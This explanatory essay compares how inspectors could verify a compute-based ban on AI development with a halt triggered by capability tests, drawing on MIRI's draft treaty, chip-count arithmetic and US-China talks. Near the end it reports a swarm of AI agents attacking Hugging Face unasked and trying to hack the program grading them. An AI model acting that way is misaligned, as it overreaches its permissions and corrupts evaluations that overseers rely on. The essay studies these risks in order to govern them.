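# Verifying Compliance with AI Development Bans and with Capability-Triggered Halts

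## What a ban and a capability-triggered halt each ask inspectors to check

In verification, one party to an agreement collects and judges evidence to satisfy itself that another is keeping it. Inspectors have verified agreements on missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons for decades. Researchers in AI governance now ask whether verification could work for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. They are interested because they worry about racing. A state that fears its rival's next model has little reason to slow down unless it can check that the rival has slowed down too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, also links verification to the risk of an AI arms race.

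States could write an agreement to stop in two ways. A blanket ban prohibits a class of AI development from the day it enters into force, usually through a limit on the computation that goes into training a model. A capability-triggered halt lets development continue until a model shows a specified capability, and then requires it to stop. Two invented clauses show the difference. In a blanket ban:

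> From the day this agreement enters into force, no Party shall train an AI model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or permit anyone under its jurisdiction to do so.

In a capability-triggered halt:

> Each Party shall test every model it trains for the ability to carry out AI research without human help. If a model reaches the agreed score, the Party shall notify the other Parties within three days and stop all training.

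The trigger is the test result or finding that starts the duty to halt. A real ban, such as the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted, would also prohibit activities other than large training runs, including some research, such as work that makes AI more capable with the same amount of computation. Some AI companies' proposals to pace development are closer to a capability-triggered halt, since they tie the pace to what testers find.

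### Training, chips and tests

A large AI model is a file of numbers called parameters. During training, chips set these numbers by repeatedly running the model on text or other data, comparing its output with a target and adjusting the parameters slightly. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task.

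Training and inference use the same chips, often in the same building, so a hall full of busy AI chips is not in itself evidence of a breach. The two have also become harder to distinguish. In reinforcement learning, developers run the model on a problem many times and adjust its parameters according to which attempts succeeded. The attempts are inference done as part of training, so negotiators of a compute limit would have to decide whether to count them.

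Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips with fast links between them, housed in data centres with their own large supplies of power and cooling. Many proposals start from compute because of this physical scale. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, that governments can count and withhold them, and that a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Monitoring chips helps inspectors estimate how much computation a developer can do, but this is only a rough guide to what the resulting model can do, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same FLOP.

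Chips differ in speed, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents: the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed. Take an H100 to do 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. No training run keeps up that rate, since chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some of them fail. Assume, then, that useful work takes up half of the peak. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so:

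10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.6 × 10²² operations per H100 per year.

This estimate assumes 50% utilisation and scales in proportion to it, from about 0.95 × 10²² FLOP at 30% to about 2.5 × 10²² at 80%. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so a limit in FLOP has to specify the precision of the operations it counts.

With this conversion, the hypothetical limit of 10²⁵ operations corresponds to about 625 H100s working for a year, or 7,500 for a month. A data centre with 100,000 H100s does 5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and would cross the limit in a little over two days. An inspector who visits once a month could miss the entire run unless something on the site keeps a record that the operator cannot alter.

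Unlike a ban, a capability-triggered halt requires dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do specified harmful or destabilising things, such as help build a weapon or automate AI research. Testers choose tasks that stand in for the ability they fear, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or improving the code that trains another model. They run the model on these tasks many times and compare its success rate with a threshold the parties agreed beforehand. The score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task when someone simply asks may succeed with a code interpreter, a hundred attempts and instructions that a specialist has spent a week refining. Two honest teams could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it has reached the threshold.

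### Whether a declaration is true, and whether it is complete

Most verification begins with a declaration, a party's own report of its chips, data centres, training runs or test results. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is true and whether it leaves anything out. Nuclear inspectors call these two properties correctness and completeness.

Correctness is easier to check because the declaration lists the sites to inspect. If a state declares 40,000 chips at a site, inspectors can visit and count them. Completeness means that nothing exists outside the declaration, which no single observation can establish. Iraq is the standard cautionary case. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it in order, while Iraq pursued an undeclared weapons programme.

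Each empty search makes it less likely that a state has an undeclared facility (a site with AI chips that it has not reported), but the chance never reaches zero. Suppose inspectors put that chance at 20% before searching, and each search would find such a site half the time. The chance falls to about 11% after one empty search and about 3% after three. This calculation assumes that the searches fail independently of one another. If the state has put its chips in an old mine and the inspectors rely on satellite photographs of rooftops, the tenth empty search adds no evidence to the first.

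Inspectors can get around part of this by adding up all the chips that manufacturers made and subtracting those that inspectors can locate. The remainder is the most a state could be hiding, provided that the sales records are good. There is currently reason to doubt them. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips. He had an interest in the matter, since he was answering allegations that Nvidia itself had smuggled chips to China, but his statement still amounts to an admission that chips end up where their maker cannot track them.

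A developer can also rent capacity in another country, a workaround that the UN Scientific Advisory Board flags for any scheme that relies on the location of chips. A complete declaration would therefore have to cover the chips that a party's developers use abroad as well as those on its own soil. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules that restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

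Under a capability-triggered halt, inspectors must check that the party has declared all its models and test results, as well as all its sites. "This model cannot automate AI research" is also a negative claim, and a low test score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not elicit it.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's list of what verifiers can check now or in the near future includes the amount of compute, its division between training and inference, the location of chips, the provenance of training data, and compliance with safety evaluation protocols. The first three are close to what a ban needs. The last covers only part of what a halt needs, because an inspector can confirm that a developer followed a testing protocol without learning whether the protocol would have revealed the capability that triggers the halt. The Board is pessimistic about verifying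 the inner workings of models, because developers themselves find many properties of their models hard to verify, and current interpretability techniques (methods for understanding what happens inside a model) cannot reliably demonstrate those properties to anyone else.

### How inspectors get their evidence

A state can gather some evidence without another state's consent, using satellites and other intelligence methods known as national technical means. The term entered arms control with the US-Soviet agreements of 1972, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. For AI, analysts would look for the construction of large buildings and for their heat and electricity demand, and would compare these with customs records and large payments for hardware. Insiders who report a violation can supply evidence that none of these sources can.

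On-site inspection requires consent, which states usually give in advance by signing the agreement. Routine visits go to declared sites, so they mostly test correctness. A challenge inspection tests completeness through a short-notice visit to any site the accuser chooses, declared or not. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every party the right to request one. No party did so in the convention's first twenty-five years, which suggests that governments find the right risky to use, since a request is a public accusation and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

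How good the evidence has to be depends on how much time there is to respond to cheating. Breakout time is how long a party that starts cheating needs to reach a decisive result. The response window is the part of that time left for other parties to detect the cheating and act on it. Within that window, inspectors must be able to catch any significant violation, meaning a breach large enough to change the strategic position. Missing smaller breaches is acceptable. A training run at 1.1 times the hypothetical limit would break the agreement but probably change nothing, while one at a hundred times the limit might be decisive.

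| | Blanket ban | Capability-triggered halt |
|---|---|---|
| What the agreement prohibits | Training above the compute limit and other listed activities, from the first day | Before the trigger, skipping tests or hiding results; after it, further development |
| What evidence a breach leaves | Chips, power use, heat and records of the training run | Test records, training logs and the model itself |
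| When inspectors must look | Continuously, or often enough that no prohibited run fits between two checks | At agreed test points before the trigger; afterwards, as often as under a ban |
| What access they need | Counts of chips and some measure of what the chips are doing | The model, or a trusted way to run tests on it; after the trigger, the chips as well |

A breach of a halt is hard to detect from outside. A data centre that trains a model the day after the trigger draws the same power and gives off the same heat as it did the day before, when the training was legal. Satellites could confirm that a state had stopped only if the site's power use and heat fell, which need not happen because the agreement may still allow inference on older models. National technical means such as satellites are therefore much more useful for verifying a ban, at least for the part that concerns large sites,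 but they are of little use for either agreement when the violation is a research idea.

The second difficulty with a halt is that it becomes a ban once the trigger occurs. Inspectors then have to show that nobody is training anywhere, including at undeclared facilities. They need everything on that day that they would need on the first day of a ban, and they cannot assemble it immediately. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated on-chip verification alone to take a few years to develop and install. The parties can therefore postpone intrusive checks on chips until the trigger only if they accept that they will not be ready to verify the halt when it occurs.

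A ban is simpler to check, but it stops every training run over the limit, including those that would have produced harmless models, and it permits a dangerous model that a clever developer trains below the limit. A halt targets dangerous models directly, but checking it requires close access to the model, which is likely to be the site's most valuable secret. Even checking a ban can expose sensitive information, because the Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security in which basic facts such as a site's location or capacity can reveal other strategic information.

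### Where governments stand

No two governments have agreed to either a ban or a capability-triggered halt. The nearest thing to a common commitment in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and binds no other state.

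Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges the pact by the standard that US law sets for security agreements with companies under foreign-investment review: effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Its author used to negotiate such agreements. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, and they use "will" only to promise regular meetings on standards and best practices. An inspector could not find a breach, because nothing in the text obliges a company to act. The audits might still be useful if companies carried them out and kept records that an outside verifier could later examine.

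The United States and China have so far agreed to little more than talks. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At that month's summit in Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

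The incident channel is a modest measure that would carry only what each government chose to declare, with nobody checking. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Each government would first need a domestic rule requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. That threshold resembles a trigger, but crossing it would start a conversation rather than a halt. Caixin's opinion column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) remarked that notification works only after something has gone wrong. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November, he did not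 say whether the channel was operating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI. When an interviewer asked what those would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

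It is uncertain whether the November round of the dialogue took place, because both accounts of it were published before the planned date. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, gave that date as 27 November, and the Caixin column of the 24th still described the round as forthcoming.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists the aims Bessent announced as exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgement in command, and alerting each other to serious incidents. The exchange on testing is somewhat relevant to a capability-triggered halt, because two governments would need a shared test before either could interpret the other's results. Verification was not among the aims, and none of them would let one government count the other's chips or check its training runs.

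## The case for checking a ban keyed to computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has worked out a blanket ban in more detail than most. Its researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI development short of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They accept that neither government is ready to sign such an agreement, so their draft mostly addresses what states could check if they did want to stop. They answer that states could check chips and how much training anyone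 does with them.

### The rules

The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Not allowed |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Not allowed, apart from approved special cases |

Before a run in the middle band, the developer must report its code, data and estimated FLOP to a new Coalition Technical Body, whose staff may study the data under supervision. On-site inspectors from the United States and from China must then each approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the model during training and can pause the run if it sees worrying capabilities.

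Post-training is further training of an existing model, for instance to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The draft also counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have released the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those files, so the draft lets people use the old models and forbids only large modifications.

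The definitions settle two of the questions that any FLOP limit raises. A training run is any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning, so the model's practice attempts would apparently count towards the total. Parties count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number of operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower the total.

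Other articles require each party to gather every set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s into declared sites within 120 days, and to update its register of them at least every 90 days. The rule covers chips that are in the same place, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job over any network. Owners keep their chips, but a company with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

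At the declared sites, inspectors monitor what the chips are doing. The techniques for this are immature, so where the Technical Body cannot be confident that chips are not doing prohibited work, the draft requires the operator to power them off and inspectors to keep verifying that they stay off. The draft depends heavily on this rule, because inspectors may struggle to tell training from inference but can tell whether a building full of chips is drawing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals, also treats complete shutdown as the option that stays reliable when monitoring leaves doubt, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

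The burden would be greatest at the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that ideal on-chip monitoring mechanisms, able to withstand a competent state, would likely take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might arrive in months. Until then, a data centre would need inspectors continuously on site or have to shut down, along with the models it runs that people already use.

### Why sixteen chips

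At 50% utilisation, sixteen H100s do about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the time to reach each line follows by division:

10²² ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁶ seconds, or about two weeks.

10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

Scher and colleagues' own estimates are half as long, at 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic. Either way, someone with sixteen chips can pass the monitoring threshold within weeks but needs years to pass the prohibition threshold. The FLOP limit caps total computation and the chip limit caps its speed, which they set so that a small operator would probably give up before reaching 10²⁴ FLOP.

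Scher and colleagues had other reasons for setting the limit at sixteen H100s. That many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so nobody acquires them by accident, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A lower limit would affect more people and be harder to enforce. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given during drafting, Scher (2025) said an earlier version set the limit at eight chips. Eight chips would take eight years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues say the parties may have to return to the eight-chip limit.

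The same arithmetic shows that the limit does little to protect the monitoring line, because a lab could finish a run of 3 × 10²² FLOP in about six weeks without a visit from an inspector. The draft requires the lab to report the run, but compliance depends mostly on the lab's honesty. Post-training is a more serious gap. Sixteen chips can reach the 10²³ FLOP limit in about five months, or half that in 8-bit, so a group could download a strong open model and use an unmonitored cluster to modify it beyond what the agreement allows.

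A group with more money could also combine clusters. A dozen sets of sixteen chips, worth about $6 million in total at 2025 prices, would do 10²⁴ FLOP in four months if slow links between the sites didn't reduce their speed, though in practice they would somewhat. The draft counts chips working on one job as a single cluster and would forbid this one, but no inspector would be at any of the twelve sites to notice.

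### Where other proposals draw the line

Other proposals set higher limits. *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets its limit at about 10²⁵ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) go up to about 10²⁷. The figures are only roughly comparable because each proposal combines its limit with different duties.

According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A limit of 10²⁵ would therefore block new models of that class, while a limit of 10²⁷ would allow models trained with up to a hundred times as much computation. MIRI's draft sets a stricter limit than either. It would have prohibited DeepSeek's V3, which was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was near the state of the art in August 2025, and was already available for free.

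A higher limit is much easier to check, as the table shows for sixteen chips at 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

| Limit on a training run | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Cluster that would need four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 years | 16 H100s |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 40 years | 160 H100s |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4,000 years | 16,000 H100s |

Suppose negotiators wanted to ignore only clusters that would need at least four years to reach the limit. With a limit of 10²⁷, they could ignore every cluster below 16,000 H100s. A cluster of that size uses about as much electricity as 16,000 homes, based on Scher's comparison of one chip to one household. With a limit of 10²⁴, they would have to look for clusters as small as two servers in a rack. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit comes down. MIRI has chosen a limit that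 gives more safety if everyone complies but makes cheating harder to find.

This may be why MIRI asks for more control over hardware than the others do. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. Aguirre's proposal includes cryptographic proofs of what a developer has trained, but Koopmanschap and Barten list no on-site inspectors in it.

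### Why count chips

Like the UN Scientific Advisory Board, MIRI bases its case on chips being physical objects made by very few companies. Besides TSMC, one bottleneck is ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. In his talk, Scher guesses that about three factories produce the main processors for AI chips, and argues that inspectors could record everything that leaves them. However, China is building its own supply chain.

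Inspectors at chip factories would see only new chips, so the agreement also has to find existing ones, which is much harder. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips still matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Ten thousand hidden chips can do the same prohibited run whether they make up 1% of the world's supply or 0.01%.

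Inspectors can also enforce a FLOP limit without judging what a model can do. MIRI would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but it uses computation instead because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. It calls computational resources "an available proxy." Inspectors who rely on this proxy don't have to determine whether a low test score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation.

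The ban still involves some judgement of capabilities. The Technical Body can pause a run in the middle band over worrying behaviour, and it may test finished models to check whether the FLOP limits are still low enough. These tests matter less than they would under a capability-triggered halt. If testers miss a capability in a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, training above 10²⁴ FLOP is still prohibited, whereas a halt that depends on detecting that capability would never begin.

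MIRI also expects a numerical limit to prevent disputes over wording, and cites the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It would also presume that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, so an accuser would not need to prove intent.

The test ban is a less comforting precedent than they suggest. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons but quarrelled over the measurements. In the 1980s American officials used seismic readings to accuse the Soviet Union of likely violations, while seismologists disagreed about how to convert those readings into kilotons. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions.

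FLOP counts would lead to similar disputes, because inspectors have to infer the total from the number of chips, the hours they ran and the operator's records. They would also have to decide where one run ends and the next begins. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, has it write a large body of text, and trains a second model of the same size on that text. Each run is under the limit, but together they are well over it. Inspectors would at least see both runs, since both fall in the middle band, but they could not decide what to do from the FLOP counts alone.

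### The argument against waiting

States could leave development alone for now and prepare to stop it later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Nate Soares, its president, advise against this in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its FLOP limits are the same as in MIRI's draft. In an opening note, they acknowledge that governments may prefer smaller steps that keep open the option of shutting down research later. But they think the situation is already out of hand, and they are not confident that it will become much clearer before it is too late. The treaty's first article rests on the same reasoning. Since nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, parties may not do anything that materially advances towards it.

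Scher compares waiting to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, and so should brake. Someone who favours a capability-triggered halt would reply that tests give some warning of the edge. The disagreement is therefore about how early tests can give that warning. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a judgement on this in their note, but no evidence for it.

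Another argument for stopping early concerns verification. I think it is stronger because it does not depend on how much warning there will be.

Today a ban only has to cover training, assuming that existing models are not dangerous to run. Once a developer has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research just by being run, the parties have to control inference as well. Ordinary customers also use chips for inference, so inspectors would need to know what the model is being asked to do, which is far more invasive than knowing that no training is under way. Scher and colleagues do not know how hard this would be and warn that it might become impossible.

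Delay also gives chips time to spread and governments time to build secret sites. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state facilities exist yet, but expect governments to build them as they come to understand what is at stake.

This is awkward for a capability-triggered halt, because the dangerous model already exists when the halt is triggered. Supporters can set the trigger well below the dangerous capability, but they then have to predict how much further development separates the two, and MIRI's authors say no one can do this reliably.

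The argument also implies that MIRI's own proposal is sufficient only for a limited time. In August 2025, checking training seemed enough to MIRI because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. Models have improved a great deal since. If that judgement no longer holds, a ban signed today would need inference checks from its first day and would lose part of its advantage over a halt.

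### Where the limit and the danger diverge

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. It calls its thresholds guesses and deliberately set them low. It has some evidence for the lower threshold, since models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. It based the upper threshold on its expectation that models trained below it with 2025 algorithms will not be dangerous.

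The limit has to fall over time because algorithms improve. By one estimate cited in the proposal, the computation needed for a given capability drops threefold each year. At that rate, sixteen chips could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in under three weeks four years from now. The proposal's main response is to prohibit the research that drives the improvement. It also lets the head of the Technical Body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it. Either government could therefore restore the old limit by withholding approval, and a country that had just found a more efficient method would have a reason to do so. A limit that the parties must keep renegotiating also protects less against disputes than a permanent one, such as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear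 tests.

Any such limit also stops harmless work, so MIRI would let the Technical Body authorise exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. But an official would then have to decide whether a project is safe, which is the kind of judgement the FLOP limit was supposed to make unnecessary. A cheat could also apply for a medical exception, and inspectors would have to read the code and data closely to detect the deception. The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council for exceptions, which makes them harder to abuse but also harder for harmless projects to get.

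Scher and colleagues defend the collateral damage by comparing the two possible mistakes. If the limit is too low, the world temporarily forgoes some useful models but keeps the ones it has. If it is too high, humanity could go extinct. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand would weigh the lost medicines and the cost to industry quite differently, and better verification would not settle that disagreement.

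The agreement would have large drawbacks. The authors concede that it would forgo beneficial capabilities, give up the American lead in AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. Scher contrasts the roughly $10 billion market for CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol, with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. Comparing the size of a market with the value of a company's shares exaggerates the gap, but governments would clearly be restricting a much bigger business.

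### What the inspectors would learn

MIRI also acknowledges that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Counting chips reveals relatively little, but in the middle band American and Chinese inspectors would check training code, which contains the methods that set one developer apart from its rivals. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the building and requires the Technical Body's staff to work with supervised, logged access, but inspectors could still remember the methods they saw.

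The Technical Body would have to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments without filtering it. In Yudkowsky and Soares' version, the agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, and only then gives the parties enough information to judge the case. That requires each government to trust the agency. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on checking for themselves, so they accept that more information will be disclosed.

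Military and intelligence data centres are a harder case, since many will exceed sixteen H100s while doing nothing related to AI. The draft lets them rely more on automated monitoring and give foreigners less physical access. The paper warns that other parties may find this unfair. The arrangement also gives inspectors the least access to the buildings where a government could most easily hide a prohibited project.

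If one side suspects such a building, it can request a challenge inspection, and the state must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. But the Council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the other treaty, a majority of the fifteen members could approve an inspection. A veto would be suspicious, and MIRI's draft lets parties respond to credible evidence of a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, force, but they would have to decide whether to do so without having seen inside the building.

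## The case for halts triggered by measured capabilities

Supporters of a capability-triggered halt accept MIRI's premise that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and they conclude that testers should examine each model during development.

A halt triggered by measured capabilities postpones the losses from stopping until there is evidence of danger. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also see a political advantage. In an August 2026 report, they observe that people disagree about slowing AI partly because they make different predictions about how far AI can automate AI research, and that concrete thresholds might let the opposing sides compromise. A government that thinks the dangerous capability is decades away loses little by promising to stop when it appears, though it would still have to admit testers.

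Stopping late may also give researchers better models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei doesn't want a halt, but his reasoning supports stopping late rather than early. It also assumes that the stop comes before the models are beyond control, which MIRI doubts.

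Capability tests measure what worries governments more directly than FLOP counts do, but a test score is still a proxy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports an argument by Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well may not help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would work backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon.

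Several governments already do some of the testing through public AI safety institutes. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British and American institutes' joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as evidence that such bodies can audit a company's model and share the results. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomatic forum AI Safety Connect, writes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which they should take extra caution with a model.

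Company thresholds and joint government tests are a weaker foundation for halts than they look. Miailhe writes that each company picks its own threshold and moves it for fear of falling behind. The joint tests involved two allied governments and developers who had agreed to them. China had no single official AI safety institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese institutions did similar work. Inspectors testing a rival country's model would have to allow for both the developer and its government wanting them to find nothing.

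### What each proposal would stop

Scholefield and colleagues come closest to an international halt with their conditional AI safety treaty, which requires oversight of developers above a compute threshold. They found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP and leave the choice to the safety institutes. Above the threshold, an institute or another public body tests the model at intervals during development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, states must make sure that the developer pauses work on that model. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and they think it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

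Because of the threshold, this treaty also depends on counting FLOP. Nobody would test a model trained below it, however capable the model turned out to be. The trigger is a judgement by the institutes, which must be convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk. They may demand a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies the hazards and gives evidence that they are under control. This is harder to game than a single score, but institutes in rival countries could reach opposite conclusions from the same safety case.

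A pause on one model leaves other developers free to catch up. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, suggested a wider pause. When a model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They resume only after they have analysed the capability, taken precautions and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme is designed for companies, and its four versions range from a voluntary pause under public pressure to a legal duty to pause. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of every participating developer.

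A looser form of the idea has since gained supporters inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to deliberately slow automated AI development. The Institute for Progress remarks that this request could cover many different policies. It is compatible with a capability trigger, but the letter doesn't propose one.

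The Institute's researchers propose a trigger that would not halt development. Under their proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, would write guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk from AI systems that carry out AI research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider how to move its chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

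The Institute's researchers don't think the present level of automation justifies even this, and they aren't asking anyone to commit to the guidelines yet. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. A shift of resources would also be harder for inspectors to confirm than a halt, because the chips would keep running and inspectors would have to learn what each job is for.

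Amodei also writes about pacing, which he says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He was alarmed that AI was speeding up AI research, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded them. His plan begins with evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, working inside each company with access like an employee's. They would examine training as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims.

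Anthropic committed to these evaluators immediately, but the rest of the plan depends on others. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's more detailed triggers are all domestic. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for a government agency that could block or withdraw models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that he modelled the agency on the US aviation regulator and wanted mandatory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He turned these ideas into principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). According to Common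 Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the principles include safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models further, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. Inspectors could check the waiting period from dated records, without judging what the model can do, if they can see every use of the model inside the company.

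In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This is a kind of trigger, but Anthropic itself would judge whether it had been met. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop whenever it cannot give enough assurance about risk.

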